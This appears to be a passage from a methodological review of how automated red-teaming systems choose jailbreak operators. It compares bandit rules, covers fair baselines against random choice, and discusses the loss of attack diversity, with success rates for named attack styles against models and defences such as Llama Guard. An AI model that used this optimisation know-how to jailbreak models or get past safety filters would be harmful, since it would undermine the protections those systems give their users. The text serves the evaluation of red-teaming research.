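The small allowance δ makes the sum drift upwards while the operator performs as usual. If rewards fall, the sum falls too. Once the sum, m, falls more than λ below its highest value so far, the rule erases the scores and counts of all operators and starts again. Restarting turned out to be more robust than reducing the weight of old results.

A higher threshold λ causes fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real drop. With δ = 0.05, a drop in success rate from 20% to 5% lowers the sum by about 0.1 per use, so a λ of 5 detects it after about 50 uses. But an operator that stays at 20% would set off a false alarm roughly once in a thousand uses. A λ of 10 takes about 100 uses to detect the drop, but false alarms are tens of thousands of uses apart. If restarts are frequent and the same operator wins again after them, λ is probably too low.

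This version of the test also detects only falls in success rate, so it misses a neglected operator that has improved. The algorithm in DaCosta and colleagues' paper reverses the sign and would detect only rises, so the sign is worth checking before copying the algorithm. A search that removes broken questions can trigger unnecessary restarts, because all the operators' success rates fall together.

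In DaCosta and colleagues' simulations, the restarting bandit beat the other rules on one scenario, but the plain bandit did best on another. *Analyzing bandit-based adaptive operator selection mechanisms* proposes computing both the average and the bonus over a sliding window of recent uses instead of restarting the bandit. This needs no alarm, but the builder has to choose the length of the window.

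### Thompson sampling with forgetting

Thompson sampling keeps a range of plausible success rates for each operator instead of a single score. For yes-or-no rewards, it needs only two numbers per operator, a and b, which both start at 1. A success adds 1 to a, and a failure adds 1 to b. To choose an operator, the rule draws a random success rate for each one from a beta distribution with that operator's a and b, then uses the operator with the highest draw. The distribution's mean is a/(a + b), and it narrows as results accumulate.

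Suppose one operator has 10 successes in 50 tries and another has 5 in 50. The second would draw the higher number about 9% of the time, so it would still get some use. If each operator had the same success rate after 200 tries as it did after 50, this would happen about 0.3% of the time. The rule therefore reduces exploration as the evidence grows, without the builder having to set a floor or a bonus.

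In this plain form, it also assumes that success rates never change. *Adaptive Operator Selection Based on Dynamic Thompson Sampling for MOEA/D* (Sun and Li, 2020) used a version that gives older results less weight. Once a + b reaches a cap C, the rule multiplies both numbers by C/(C + 1) after every update, which keeps their sum at C. The mean is then updated exactly like the score in probability matching with a learning rate of 1/(C + 1), so a result loses half its influence after about 0.7 × C further uses of that operator.

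If C is too low, the search never settles on one operator. With C = 20, an operator with a mean of 10% would still draw a higher value than one at 20% about 17% of the time, and the example has four operators at 10%. In the log, the leading operator's share of tries would level off well below what its results justify. If C is too high, the rule keeps using an operator long after its recent results have dropped. A cap of 200 would suit the example because it takes roughly that many tries to tell the operators apart.

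Sun and Li tested an algorithm that chooses among five operators on 19 numerical problems and reported better results than four other algorithms. None of the four was a version of their own algorithm that picked operators at random, so the experiment doesn't show how much the selection rule contributed.

### When one score per operator is not enough

The rules described so far give each operator a single score for the whole search. This works badly if the best operator depends on the test question, for example if half the questions are of type X, half are of type Y, and each type has a different best operator.

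| Operator | Success on type X | Success on type Y | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 30% | 2% | 16% |
| B | 5% | 20% | 12.5% |
| C | 17% | 17% | 17% |

A global score would favour C, which is not the best operator for any question. Using A on type X and B on type Y would succeed 25% of the time. The obvious remedy is to keep separate scores for each type, which any of the rules above can use, but each score is then based on half as many tries.

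*AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026) used this approach in a red-teaming system with 45 seed prompts, 15 each for reasoning, instruction-following and tool use. The target was Llama 3.1 8B, a deliberate choice of a weak model, and the failures were mistakes such as breaking a length limit. The system made up to five tries per seed, choosing among five operators by ε-greedy with ε = 0.2 and keeping separate scores for each category.

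Every seed eventually produced a failure, but instruction-following seeds took an average of 2.4 tries, compared with 1.1 for reasoning and tool use. An operator that adds a misleading constraint had a mean reward of 1.00 on reasoning and tool use but 0.33 on instruction-following, a difference that can't be seen in its overall mean of 0.56.

The published operator counts cover only 30 seeds and 46 uses, or about three uses for each combination of operator and category. They also imply that the misleading constraint failed in all seven of its uses on instruction-following, which would make its mean reward there 0, not the reported 0.33. The other operators succeeded in 10 of their 17 uses in that category, so the misleading constraint probably is weak there. However, a second model could take over the rewriting from the second try onwards, which makes it harder to compare operators used early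 with those used late.

Khandelwal concludes that choosing operators uniformly wastes effort. This is plausible, but the study did not test random choice, and a rule with three tries per score cannot have learned much. Two operators succeeded every time, but one was used only four times and the other twice, so their results are compatible with true success rates as low as 40% and 16%, respectively.

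The context does not have to be the question's category. Goel and colleagues' search, for example, keeps scores by original template.

### Q-learning and contextual bandits

Q-learning extends separate scores to situations that change as the search proceeds. It describes the current situation as a state, s, which might combine the question's category with the last operator used. It keeps a value Q(s, a) for using operator a in that state. If the operator earns reward r and leads to state s′, the update is

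new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + β × (r + γ × (highest Q in s′) − Q(s, a)).

The learning rate β plays the same role as α above. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to future rewards. With γ = 0.9, an operator that brings no immediate reward but leads to a state with value 0.3 is credited with 0.27. So Q-learning can credit an expansion that only helps after a later step shortens the prompt, provided the state records that the prompt has been expanded.

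Keeping a separate value for each operator in each state takes many tries. Three categories and five possible last operators make 15 states, and five operators in each make 75 values. A budget of 4,000 tries would allow an average of 53 tries per value. If many values in the log have hardly changed from their starting point, there are too many states. Khandelwal also looked at which operators worked after which others and reported three sequences that always succeeded. But the 46 uses included only 16 steps from one operator to another, so this is little more than anecdote.

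*Adaptive Operator Selection Utilising Generalised Experience* (Aydin, Durgut and Rakib, 2024) replaces the table of values with 19 features that describe the search, such as the diversity of the candidates and the share of recent improvements, so the rule can apply what it has learned to new states. The paper compares this rule with random choice among the same four operators, running each 30 times per problem.

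The learned rule improved on random choice consistently, but only slightly for such an elaborate method. On OneMax, random choice did better on the three smallest problems and the learned rule on the 16 larger ones. On the largest, with 5,000 bits, the learned rule averaged 3,905 ones and random choice 3,855. On 30 harder knapsack problems, the learned rule had the higher average on 27, but the difference was statistically significant on only five, and the gain averaged about 0.4%.

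They also tested whether the learned rule could apply experience from one problem to another. When a version that keeps learning across runs started with experience from a 2,500-bit problem, its average on the largest problem rose from 3,911 to 4,043. The same experience made it slightly worse on the six smallest problems. A red team that reuses scores from an earlier target could see either effect, depending on how similar the new target is.

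A contextual bandit also uses features, but ignores what happens after the next reward. The common linear version describes each prompt by a list of numbers, x, and learns a list of weights, w, for each operator. It picks the operator with the highest value of

w·x + c × √(xᵀA⁻¹x).

The first term is the predicted reward. The second is a bonus for prompts unlike those the search has already tried the operator on. The matrix A records those earlier prompts. It starts as the identity matrix, and each use of the operator adds xxᵀ to it. The weights are A⁻¹ times a sum over the earlier prompts, where each term is a prompt's features multiplied by its reward.

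If x encodes only the question's category, the bonus becomes c/√(1 + n), where n is the number of times the operator has been used in that category, and the rule again keeps a separate score for each operator in each category. With richer features, a success on one prompt raises the predicted reward for similar prompts, so the search can choose reasonable operators for a question it has never tried.

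This relies on the features capturing what makes an operator work. A standard text embedding turns a prompt into hundreds of numbers, so each operator would need hundreds of weights. A 4,000-try search with a 12% success rate has only 480 successes to fit them all. A few well-chosen features, such as risk category and prompt length, are a safer start. The builder should log each prediction next to the actual result. If prompts with a predicted success rate of 30% succeed no more often than those predicted at 10%, the features are not helping.

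### What the bandit adds in Red-Bandit

The main idea of *Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025; published at ACL 2026) is to choose attack styles with a bandit. Its operators are ten styles, such as role play, slang and historical scenarios. For each style, the researchers trained a small add-on to the language model Mistral-7B by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when a safety classifier judged the resulting prompt unsafe. At test time, the bandit picks a style for each prompt and gets its reward from a classifier that checks the target's answer.

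The training and the bandit could each explain the results, so each was switched on and off separately. The table gives the success rate on Llama-3.1-8B with one prompt per question. An attack counted as a success if the answer contained no refusal phrase.

| Attackers | Styles picked uniformly at random | Styles picked by ε-greedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without reinforcement learning | 38.5% | 50.9% |
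| With reinforcement learning | 55.8% | 58.7% |

The bandit added 12.4 percentage points with untrained attackers but only 2.9 with trained ones. In Sobotka and colleagues' programs, better operators also reduced the advantage of learning at first. On the 104-question test set, 2.9 points is three questions. If the runs were independent, chance alone would typically move such a difference by about 7 points, so even the larger gain is uncertain, especially since the judge only checks for refusal phrases.

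The comparison covers only one target and one prompt per question. Red-Bandit succeeded on 36.6% of questions against GPT-4o using ε-greedy and 29.8% using UCB when it had one prompt per question. With ten prompts, UCB was ahead, 93.3% to 85.6%. UCB spread its tries more evenly, and variety probably helps when one success in ten attempts is enough. Random choice would then be a strong competitor, but the ten-prompt experiment did not include it.

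Ziakas and colleagues also suggest using the bandit's choices to diagnose a target's weaknesses, but the most-used style was the same under both bandit rules for only one of the four targets they analysed.

| Target | Style UCB used most | Style ε-greedy used most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hypotheticals (17%) | Hypotheticals (76%) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Historical scenarios (35%) | Uncommon dialects (71%) |
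| GPT-4o-mini | Historical scenarios (23%) | Uncommon dialects (46%) |
| GPT-4o | Historical scenarios (24%) | Slang (46%) |

On GPT-4o, ε-greedy used slang in 46% of its tries and UCB in 7%. At least one of these shares probably reflects luck in the early tries. A large share shows only that the rule chose a style often, so a team that wants to know whether the target is vulnerable to that style should test all the styles equally often.

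### Matching the rule to the search

The numbers of tries in the table are for success rates of roughly 10% to 20%. They should be about ten times higher if operators succeed on only 1% or 2% of tries.

| Conditions | Rule to try | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer than about 50 tries per operator | Uniform random choice | The budget estimate. Simonides found no clear gain from UCB with about 40 tries per operator. |
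| More tries, up to ten operators, yes-or-no reward | Thompson sampling | Sun and Li got good results on numerical problems, but without a random baseline. |
| The same, with a graded reward | UCB with c well below 2 | The calculation for five operators, and DaCosta and colleagues' advice on short runs. |
| More than ten operators | Drop the weakest after a pilot, then use one of the rules above | The arithmetic of the floor, and Voigt's finding that researchers often screen operators first. |
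| The best operator changes gradually | Thompson sampling with a cap, or adaptive pursuit | Thierens's simulation supports adaptive pursuit, with much less noise than a judge produces. |
| The best operator changes suddenly, for example after an update to the target | A bandit that restarts | DaCosta and colleagues found it best on one artificial scenario, but the plain bandit best on another. |
| A few known question categories | Separate scores, once each operator has about 50 tries per category | Khandelwal's 46 uses suggest that operators differ by category. |
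| Many relevant features and thousands of tries | Contextual bandit, or Q-learning if chains of operators help | Aydin and colleagues found small gains over random choice with Q-learning. None of the experiments above tests a linear contextual bandit. |

Thompson sampling with a cap is a sensible default for a first version. It has one setting, works with batches and takes about ten lines of code. Probability matching is hard to recommend at any budget, because it stays close to random choice even when its scores are exact.

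## Testing a learned schedule against random choice

A builder can measure what a selection rule contributes to a search by running the same search without it. Researchers who attack AI systems have sometimes skipped this step. *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information* (2019) found that carefully computed disturbances lowered the scores of game-playing programs no more than random noise did, and criticised earlier work for not using noise as a baseline.

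### Four versions of one search

A learned schedule can beat random choice for two reasons. It finds out which operators are good, and it changes its choices as the search goes on. A short pilot can do the first job without any learning during the search, so a fair test needs four arms, or versions of the search:

1. Uniform random choice.
2. The operator that did best in a pilot, used every time.
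3. Fixed unequal weights from the same pilot. The best of five operators might get 60% of the uses and the others 10% each, from the first query to the last.
4. The learned schedule.

The table shows expected successes over 4,000 tries for the five operators from the budget estimate (one at 20%, four at 10%). The learned schedule is the crude one that tries each operator 50 times and then commits to one. In the last column, a different operator becomes best after 2,000 tries, and the learner tests all five again at that point.

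| Arm | Same operator stays best | Best operator changes halfway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform random choice | 480 | 480 |
| Best operator from the pilot | 800 | 600 |
| Fixed weights from the pilot | 640 | 540 |
| Learned schedule | 703 | 688 |

The learned schedule finds over 200 more successes than random choice in both columns, so a test with only those two arms could not distinguish the two situations. In the first, the builder would do better to switch the learning off and use the best operator. In the second, adapting yields at least 88 more successes than any choice based on a pilot.

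The third arm matters most when a mixture of operators beats any single one, as in GPTFuzzer. It keeps the mixture but fixes the weights, so the gap between the third and fourth arms measures what adaptation adds.

The table does not count the pilot's tries, which add little to each search if a team reuses the results in many searches. If the pilot's tries have to come out of the 4,000, the second arm becomes the crude learner. Either way, the learned schedule should start with the pilot's results too, or the comparison will favour the fixed arms.

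A team without a pilot can build the third arm after running the learned schedule. It records each operator's share of the uses, then runs a new search with those shares fixed from the start. If the new search does as well, the timing of the learner's choices made no difference.

### What to hold equal and what to report

All four arms need the same operators, rewriting model, seeds, judge and rule for keeping candidates. They also need the same rules for choosing seeds and abandoning weak templates, since these can affect the result more than operator choice does. Each arm's budget should cover everything it uses, including training and the trial runs that tuned its settings.

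The main result should be the number of distinct test questions broken, measured at several query budgets. Success per attempt can't replace it, because a search can raise that figure by breaking the same easy questions repeatedly. Results at a single budget can also mislead. On GPT-4o, Goel and colleagues' system, TurboFuzzLLM, broke 98% of the questions with 4,000 queries, while GPTFuzzer broke 28%. With 20,000 queries, the figures were 100% and 69%, so the gap shrank from 70 points to 31.

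Queries per break, the total number of queries divided by the number of questions broken, is useful only if some versions finish early. When every version uses its whole budget, it gives the same information as the success rate. For example, one reduced version of TurboFuzzLLM broke 144 questions at 27.59 queries each and another broke 152 at 26.14, so both used about 3,973 queries in total. The number of queries each version needed to break the first half of the questions is more informative.

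The last thing to report is the spread across repeated runs. The number of runs needed for each version is roughly

16 × (s / d)²,

where s is the standard deviation between runs and d is the difference the builder wants to detect. If s is 10 percentage points, detecting a 10-point difference takes about 16 runs of each version. A 20-point difference takes five or six, slightly more than the formula gives, because it is too optimistic for very few runs. Using the same order of test questions in every arm removes one source of spread.

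Five runs of four arms at 4,000 queries each come to 80,000 queries. This is probably why hardly any published test meets the standard.

### The TurboFuzzLLM ablation

Goel and colleagues removed parts of TurboFuzzLLM one at a time and tested it against GPT-4o with 200 questions and 4,000 queries. The system has one learned policy that chooses the operator and another, a bandit, that chooses the template to alter. During the warm-up, the search tries the original templates before altering any.

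| Version | Questions broken | Successful templates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | 98% | 38 |
| Random operator choice | 75% | 22 |
| GPTFuzzer's tree-based template choice | 72% | 14 |
| Neither learned policy | 76% | 20 |
| Without the five new operators | 54% | 17 |
| Without the warm-up | 93% | 43 |
| Without early stopping of weak templates | 31% | 5 |
| Without early stopping or warm-up | 42% | 7 |

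The first four rows cover every combination of the two policies. Learned operator choice raised the result from 75% to 98% when the bandit chose templates, but lowered it from 76% to 72% when the tree-based rule chose them. The 23-point gain therefore depended on both learned operator choice and the way templates were chosen.

One possible explanation is that each policy depends on the other. The operator policy keeps separate scores for each original template's descendants. If the search started with GPTFuzzer's 77 templates, the policy's 11 operators (five old, five new and one that leaves the template unchanged) would need 847 scores. A budget of 4,000 queries allows only a few hundred new templates, so most scores would have no data. A bandit that repeatedly chose descendants of a few promising templates would concentrate the data where the operator policy can use it.

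The other explanation is luck. The best template the system found, used alone, jailbroke GPT-4o on 69 of 100 new questions. A run that finds such a template early will do well under almost any selection rule, so results could easily differ by tens of percentage points between runs that find one and runs that don't. Goel and colleagues report one figure per version, with no repeated runs or error bars. The three reduced versions are within eight questions of one another, which is too close to rank them. The gap between them and the full system is too large to be explained by the sample of questions, but a lucky run could account for some of it.

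A large gain is somewhat surprising given how the policy picks operators. After its early exploration ends, it picks uniformly at random 20% of the time and otherwise picks operators in proportion to their scores. This is close to probability matching, which gains little unless the operators differ greatly. The operators probably did differ greatly here, since removing one of the new ones cut the result to 61% and removing another cut it only to 95%.

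The 31% result without early stopping is also hard to interpret, because removing the warm-up as well raised it to 42%. Without early stopping, the warm-up tries each original template on every unbroken question. At least 138 questions were still unbroken at the end, so 4,000 queries would cover at most 29 templates. If the pool held 77, the search used all its queries during the warm-up, before altering any template, and the 31% would reflect only that unfinished warm-up.

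The comparison includes the first and fourth arms of a fair test but omits the two pilot-based arms. A designer can conclude from it that better operators helped at least as much as better selection. It is unknown how much of the 23 points would remain over five repeated runs.

### Learning which combinations to try

*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger comparison with random choice. It builds on WildTeaming, a 2024 method that draws on more than 50,000 harmful requests and 13,000 tactics, most of them collected from the internet. In each attempt, WildTeaming combines a random request with random tactics, and an attacker model writes a prompt from them.

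The adaptive version uses the same texts, attacker and judge. Before each attempt, it draws 500 random combinations and scores them with a contextual bandit, a neural network with 2,201 weights that uses Thompson sampling. It then tries the highest-scoring combination. It cannot reuse a combination that has already succeeded, so the network has to generalise to similar ones.

Each cell in the table gives the share of 10,000 attempts that succeeded, with one tactic per attempt. The subtle bandit explores more and exploits less than the aggressive one.

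| Target | Random (WildTeaming) | Subtle bandit | Aggressive bandit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 25.2% | 36.3% | 56.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.3% | 24.7% | 55.8% |

With this many attempts, random variation in individual outcomes shifts each figure by only about half a point. Zymet and colleagues report no repeated runs, so nobody knows how much a second bandit would differ from the first. Still, gains of this size on all three targets are very unlikely to be due to chance.

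It is less clear what the bandit learned, because it chose the harmful request as well as the tactic. Its success rate could rise simply because it learned to choose requests that the target is more willing to answer. Zymet and colleagues found that the aggressive bandit narrowed its range of requests but hardly narrowed its range of tactics, which suggests that much of the gain came from choosing easier requests. On Llama-3-70B, it had five times as many successes as random choice, but those successes covered only 22% more distinct requests. A red team with a fixed list of requests could not use most of that gain.

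A second experiment did use a fixed set of requests, 400 from the public benchmark HarmBench. A bandit trained beforehand chose only the tactic and had up to 150 attempts per request. It succeeded on all the requests against Mistral-7B and on 93.4% against Llama-3-70B. But the experiment compared the bandit only with published results from other systems, not with random choice, which might also do well with so many attempts. If random tactics succeed just 2% of the time on a request, they have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 150 attempts.

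The transfer experiment by Zymet and colleagues comes closest to the missing third experimental arm. They trained a bandit on one target, then ran it without further updates for 5,000 attempts on another.

| Target and setting | Random | Frozen, trained on the other target | Learned on this target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B, subtle | 25.2% | 31.2% | 36.3% |
| Mistral-7B, aggressive | 25.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |
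| Llama-3-70B, subtle | 8.8% | 18.4% | 15.5% |
| Llama-3-70B, aggressive | 8.8% | 25.4% | 45.0% |

On Mistral-7B, the frozen aggressive bandit got 96% of the gain over random choice without adapting to that model. On Llama-3-70B it got less than half, so learning on the target helped there. The subtle bandit did better on Llama-3-70B when frozen, probably because it had finished learning before its attempts began to count. Comparing the bandits only with random choice would have made all these gains look like the result of adaptation.

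Zymet and colleagues also chose the exploration settings after trial runs on Mistral-7B, and the 10,000 attempts do not include those runs. The same judge rewarded the bandit and scored the final results, so the bandit may have learned to exploit that judge's mistakes.

### RLbreaker and other weak baselines

Two years earlier, Chen, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *When LLM Meets DRL*, had trained a neural network to choose among GPTFuzzer's five operators based on the current prompt. Their system, RLbreaker, jailbroke Llama-2-70B on 52.5% of the test questions, against 15% for GPTFuzzer. When they replaced the trained network with random choice, the success rate fell notably on a smaller Llama 2 model and on GPT-3.5. They show this only in a bar chart, without giving the numbers or a significance test.

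The random version may also have started from worse templates. RLbreaker begins its attacks with templates produced during training, and the random version had no training phase. If it also lacked those templates, that caused part of the drop, independently of operator choice. That part could be large, because changing the starting templates in Yu and colleagues' experiment changed the number of queries GPTFuzzer needed about eightfold.

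Chen and Nie's group also gave a theoretical argument for guided search, comparing two ways to find one square in a grid of n² squares. A systematic sweep needs at most n² visits, while random guessing needs about 3n² for a 95% chance. The sweep is faster because it never visits a square twice, and a random search that avoided repeats would be just as fast. Neither search learns anything, so the example supports removing duplicate prompts but has no bearing on whether to learn which operator to use.

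Some studies do not compare their method with random choice. Mohammedalamen and colleagues compared their learned choice only with unmodified questions. Nearly any search should beat that baseline because the search gets more attempts. In *Breaking the Illusion of Review Reliability under Static Evaluation*, Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how much extra attempts can help. They rewrote the abstracts of scientific papers to see whether AI reviewers would raise their scores. A single fixed rewrite missed more than half of the vulnerable papers that they found by trying up to ten varied rewrites of the same kind, without any learning.

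Their system also chooses among six rewriting strategies using feedback from the last attempt. When they switched the feedback off, the system kept returning to the same strategies and did much worse. But when they picked strategies at random, it did only slightly worse than with feedback on two of the reviewers and about equally well on the third. Removing the feedback can therefore leave a system that does worse than random choice, and comparing against that system makes the learning look more valuable than it is.

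Other published comparisons address related questions. *Reasoning as an Attack Surface* (2026) compared an adaptive mutation rate with a random one on Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking. The adaptive rate succeeded on every question, while the random rate succeeded on 88% and took 2.7 times as long per success. The mutation rate controls how strongly a prompt is altered, so this result may not apply to the choice of operator. Khandelwal reports an "operator ablation", but it averages each operator's rewards from saved logs and removes nothing from the search.

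*RedTWIZ* (2025) compared a neutral baseline, equal rotation among attack strategies, with ε-greedy, UCB and Thompson sampling. Its team had a limited number of attempts in a red-teaming competition, and the counts are small. One strategy succeeded in 81% to 83% of its uses under three of the four rules. Under the fourth, it succeeded in four of seven uses (57%), which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 18% to 90%.

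Screening operators with a pilot run is simpler than any of these rules and requires no learning rule. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) ranked nine operators in a preliminary run, then added them to the search in that order. The best four reached 90% on its strictest measure, and all nine reached 85.7%. Judging by the percentages, the test set probably had about 50 questions, so the difference is around two questions. The shorter list did at least as well as the full one.

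### A recent comparison with pilot data

*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) is the study closest to a four-arm test. It schedules 30 ready-made attacks instead of operators that alter earlier prompts, so nothing the search finds can improve later attempts. For each of 100 questions, the search tries up to five attacks, stopping when one succeeds.

The study compared a random order, a fixed order based on a pilot, and Thompson sampling with and without the pilot's results. Thompson sampling updated its scores after each question. Each cell gives the share of questions broken on the first attempt and the share broken within five attempts.

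| Target | Random order | Fixed order from pilot | Thompson sampling, no pilot | Thompson sampling with pilot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15%, 83% | 92%, 99% | 78%, 96% | 86%, 99% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 18%, 74% | 59%, 90% | 47%, 80% | 50%, 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5%, 19% | 36%, 77% | 40%, 64% | 43%, 78% |

On GPT-5.2, Thompson sampling broke 64% of the questions within five attempts, even without a pilot, compared with 19% for random order. A few hundred attempts were enough to achieve this because the attacks differ so much in strength.

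The fixed order removes nearly all of that advantage. Thompson sampling with the pilot's results matched the fixed order on DeepSeek and GPT-5.2 within five attempts and did slightly worse on Gemma. Its first attempts on DeepSeek and Gemma were clearly worse. One likely reason is that a setting counts the pilot as only five attempts per attack, although it covered 50 questions. The search therefore keeps trying attacks that the pilot had already shown to be weak.

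Adaptation became more useful when the target changed after the pilot. The study added three defences to GPT-5.2 but kept the old pilot results. With Llama Guard, a model that detects harmful content, the pilot's top attack dropped out of the top ten. Thompson sampling broke 25% of the questions within five attempts, compared with 19% for the fixed order. Under a second defence, Thompson sampling broke 55% and the fixed order 51%. Under a third, both broke 62%, but Thompson sampling broke 25% on the first attempt, compared with 12% for the fixed order.

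These gains are modest compared with how much the results varied with question order. Across five orderings of the same questions, Thompson sampling's success rate within five attempts varied by 7 points with Llama Guard and by 8 under the second defence. Combining the feedback with a language model's ranking of the attacks for each question helped more, and succeeded on 35% of the questions with Llama Guard. The ranking used about 11,800 tokens per question, roughly as many as the attacks, though about 90% of its input came from a cache.

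The random arm has a flaw that probably exaggerates some of the gaps. On DeepSeek, the random order broke 15% of questions on the first attempt and 72% within three. If every question had its own random order, three attempts could break at most about three times as many questions as one, or 45%. So the study seems to have shuffled the attacks once and used that order, which happened to begin with weak attacks, for every question.

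The pilot also required 1,500 attempts to run 30 attacks on 50 questions, about six times as many as Thompson sampling made in one test on GPT-5.2. A team that tests a target once would do better to skip the pilot and learn as it goes, but a team that tests the same target every week could reuse the fixed order until its results start to get worse.

### Older targets and rarer successes

Most of this evidence comes from tests on old models. RLbreaker's targets and the version of Mistral-7B that Zymet and colleagues attacked date from 2023. GPT-4o and both newer Llama models came out in 2024. Only *Budgeted Attack Scheduling* compared learned with random choice of attacks on models as recent as GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025.

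Newer models usually resist more attacks, which both strengthens and weakens the case for learning. It strengthens the case because good choices matter more when most options fail. The aggressive bandit multiplied the success rate by 2.3 on Mistral-7B and by 5.1 on Llama-3-70B, where random choice succeeded much less often. With the ready-made attacks, the gap between random order and Thompson sampling was also widest on GPT-5.2, the hardest of the three targets.

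But a learner needs successes to learn from. If random combinations succeeded 0.1% of the time, 10,000 attempts would produce about ten successes, far too few to train a network with 2,201 weights. A judge that wrongly marked 1% of the failures as successes would add about 100 false ones, so the bandit would mostly learn which prompts the judge misclassifies. On such a target, a stricter judge that was never used as a reward in the search should count the final successes.

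The aggressive bandit trained on Mistral-7B nearly tripled the success rate on Llama-3-70B without any further learning. This suggests that a team facing a resistant model could first learn weights on a weaker one, where successes are common, and use them unchanged in the third arm of its test. The fourth arm would start from the same weights and keep adapting.

Rare successes also increase the number of queries the test needs. Suppose one version succeeds on four of 200 questions per run and another succeeds on eight. Even if chance on each question were the only source of variation, showing that the second is better would take about six runs of each. At 4,000 queries per run, the comparison would take 48,000 queries.

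## Keeping the search from narrowing to a few kinds of failure

A search earns more reward for finding 500 versions of one failure than for finding 20 different failures once each. A learned schedule therefore tends to concentrate on whichever failure it found first, and a test that counts only successes will score this narrowing as an improvement.

### How a learned schedule loses coverage

The narrowing comes from a loop:

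1. An operator succeeds a few times early on, by luck or because it suits an easy weakness, and the selection rule raises its probability.
2. The successful prompts enter the pool and become seeds, so later candidates resemble them.
3. Those candidates exploit the same weakness, and the reward counts every success as new, which raises the operator's score again.

The pool can narrow even if the search picks operators at random. Suppose it starts with five templates that exploit weakness X and five that exploit weakness Y. Each new template exploits the same weakness as its seed. New templates succeed 20% of the time if they exploit X and 10% if they exploit Y. If the search picks seeds at random and keeps every success, X's share of the pool grows on average from 50% to about 80% after 500 tries and 91% after 2,900. A learned rule speeds up the narrowing by favouring the operators that work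 best on X.

Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, looked for where in the loop narrowing begins. The attacker, a language model trained by reinforcement learning, had no list of operators to choose from, but it also learned only from success. In all 72 training updates from three earlier runs, the successful attacks were more alike than the full set of attacks they came from. In new runs, attacks that most resembled an earlier success were about 13 percentage points more likely to succeed than the others.

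Late in one run, more than 80% of attacks began with the same four words. Those attacks succeeded 62% of the time and the others 52%, so the attacker had largely abandoned alternatives that worked nearly as well. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this narrowing as a common problem that occurs even when the neglected options earn equal reward.

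Attacks narrowed sooner when the target stayed fixed, as it does in most red-teaming searches. Tava measured their spread as the average distance between attacks written for the same question. After 12 updates of the attacker, spread had fallen by 50% against a fixed target and by 11% against a target that was also trained to resist. By update 24, it had fallen by nearly half in both versions. Tava ran each version only once. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) had already found that spread fell by 37% to 39% in three runs, while the success rate of first attempts rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%.

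*Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) attributes this narrowing to the usual training goal of maximising expected reward. It instead trains the attacker to produce each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. Probability matching chooses operators in the same way, which makes it slow to exploit the best operator but also preserves variety.

### Operators, prompts and risk categories

A search can narrow by using few operators, writing similar prompts or finding failures in only a few risk categories, and any of these can happen without the others.

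In the scheduling study with ready-made attacks, one attack against DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded on 92% of the questions at the first attempt. A search that used only this attack would cover nearly every question, even though its choice of operators would be as narrow as possible.

In one of Tava's runs, the mix of attack strategies became more even, but attacks that used the same strategy on the same question grew more alike, and the average distance between them fell from 0.208 to 0.130. Someone who logged only the strategies could have concluded that variety was improving.

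The aggressive bandit in Zymet and colleagues' Adaptive Instruction Composition narrowed the range of its requests, but on Mistral-7B it still used about 480 different tactics in every 500 successes, close to the 500 that random choice used. On Llama-3-70B, its successful requests leaned towards medical and health topics.

### Five times the successes from 1.2 times the requests

The table shows Zymet and colleagues' results on Llama-3-70B with 10,000 attempts per version. Similarity is the average cosine similarity between text embeddings, where 1 means the texts are practically the same.

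| | Random choice | Subtle bandit | Aggressive bandit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Successes | 876 | 1,552 | 4,500 |
| Distinct requests among them | 864 | 1,321 | 1,052 |
| Distinct tactics among them | 876 | 1,414 | 2,933 |
| Similarity between attacks | 0.262 | 0.265 | 0.352 |
| Similarity between requests | 0.146 | 0.152 | 0.240 |

The aggressive bandit succeeded more than four times, on average, on each request it broke. At the rate random choice broke requests, it would have needed about 12,200 attempts to break as many as the aggressive bandit. The subtle bandit broke the most requests on all three targets, and its attacks were about as similar to each other as those from random choice. Random choice would have needed about 15,400 attempts to match the subtle bandit on Llama-3-70B.

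A version with more successes has more chances to include different requests. Ecologists face the same problem when they count species in samples of different sizes, so they compare random subsamples of equal size, a method called rarefaction. In a random subsample of 876 successes, the subtle bandit would have at most about 800 distinct requests and the aggressive one at most about 630, compared with 864 for random choice. Random choice therefore gives the most variety per success, although the subtle bandit gives the most per attempt.

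A log that covers only short periods can hide the repetition. Each block of 300 successes from the aggressive bandit contained about 240 distinct requests, but all 15 blocks together contained only 1,052 because the bandit kept returning to the same requests.

Giving the attacker three tactics per attempt instead of one also reduced repetition. On Llama-3.3-70B, the aggressive bandit's successes fell from 5,579 to 3,711, but its distinct requests rose from 1,900 to 2,725. The bandit may simply have learned more slowly, since it had more inputs to learn from.

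### When to let the search narrow

Concentrating the search on one kind of failure is useful when a developer is about to repair a known weakness. A handful of successful attacks shows that the weakness exists, but the developer needs many variants to train the model on, and others held back from training to check that the repair works on unfamiliar prompts. This search is best run separately, with its own budget and operator scores. Otherwise the operators that suit one weakness will dominate the broad search as well.

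In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) let an attacker concentrate on easy failures, then trained the target to refuse the prompts the attacker had found. They then reset the attacker to its original state and repeated the process. Because the old prompts no longer earned a reward, the attacker had to find others.

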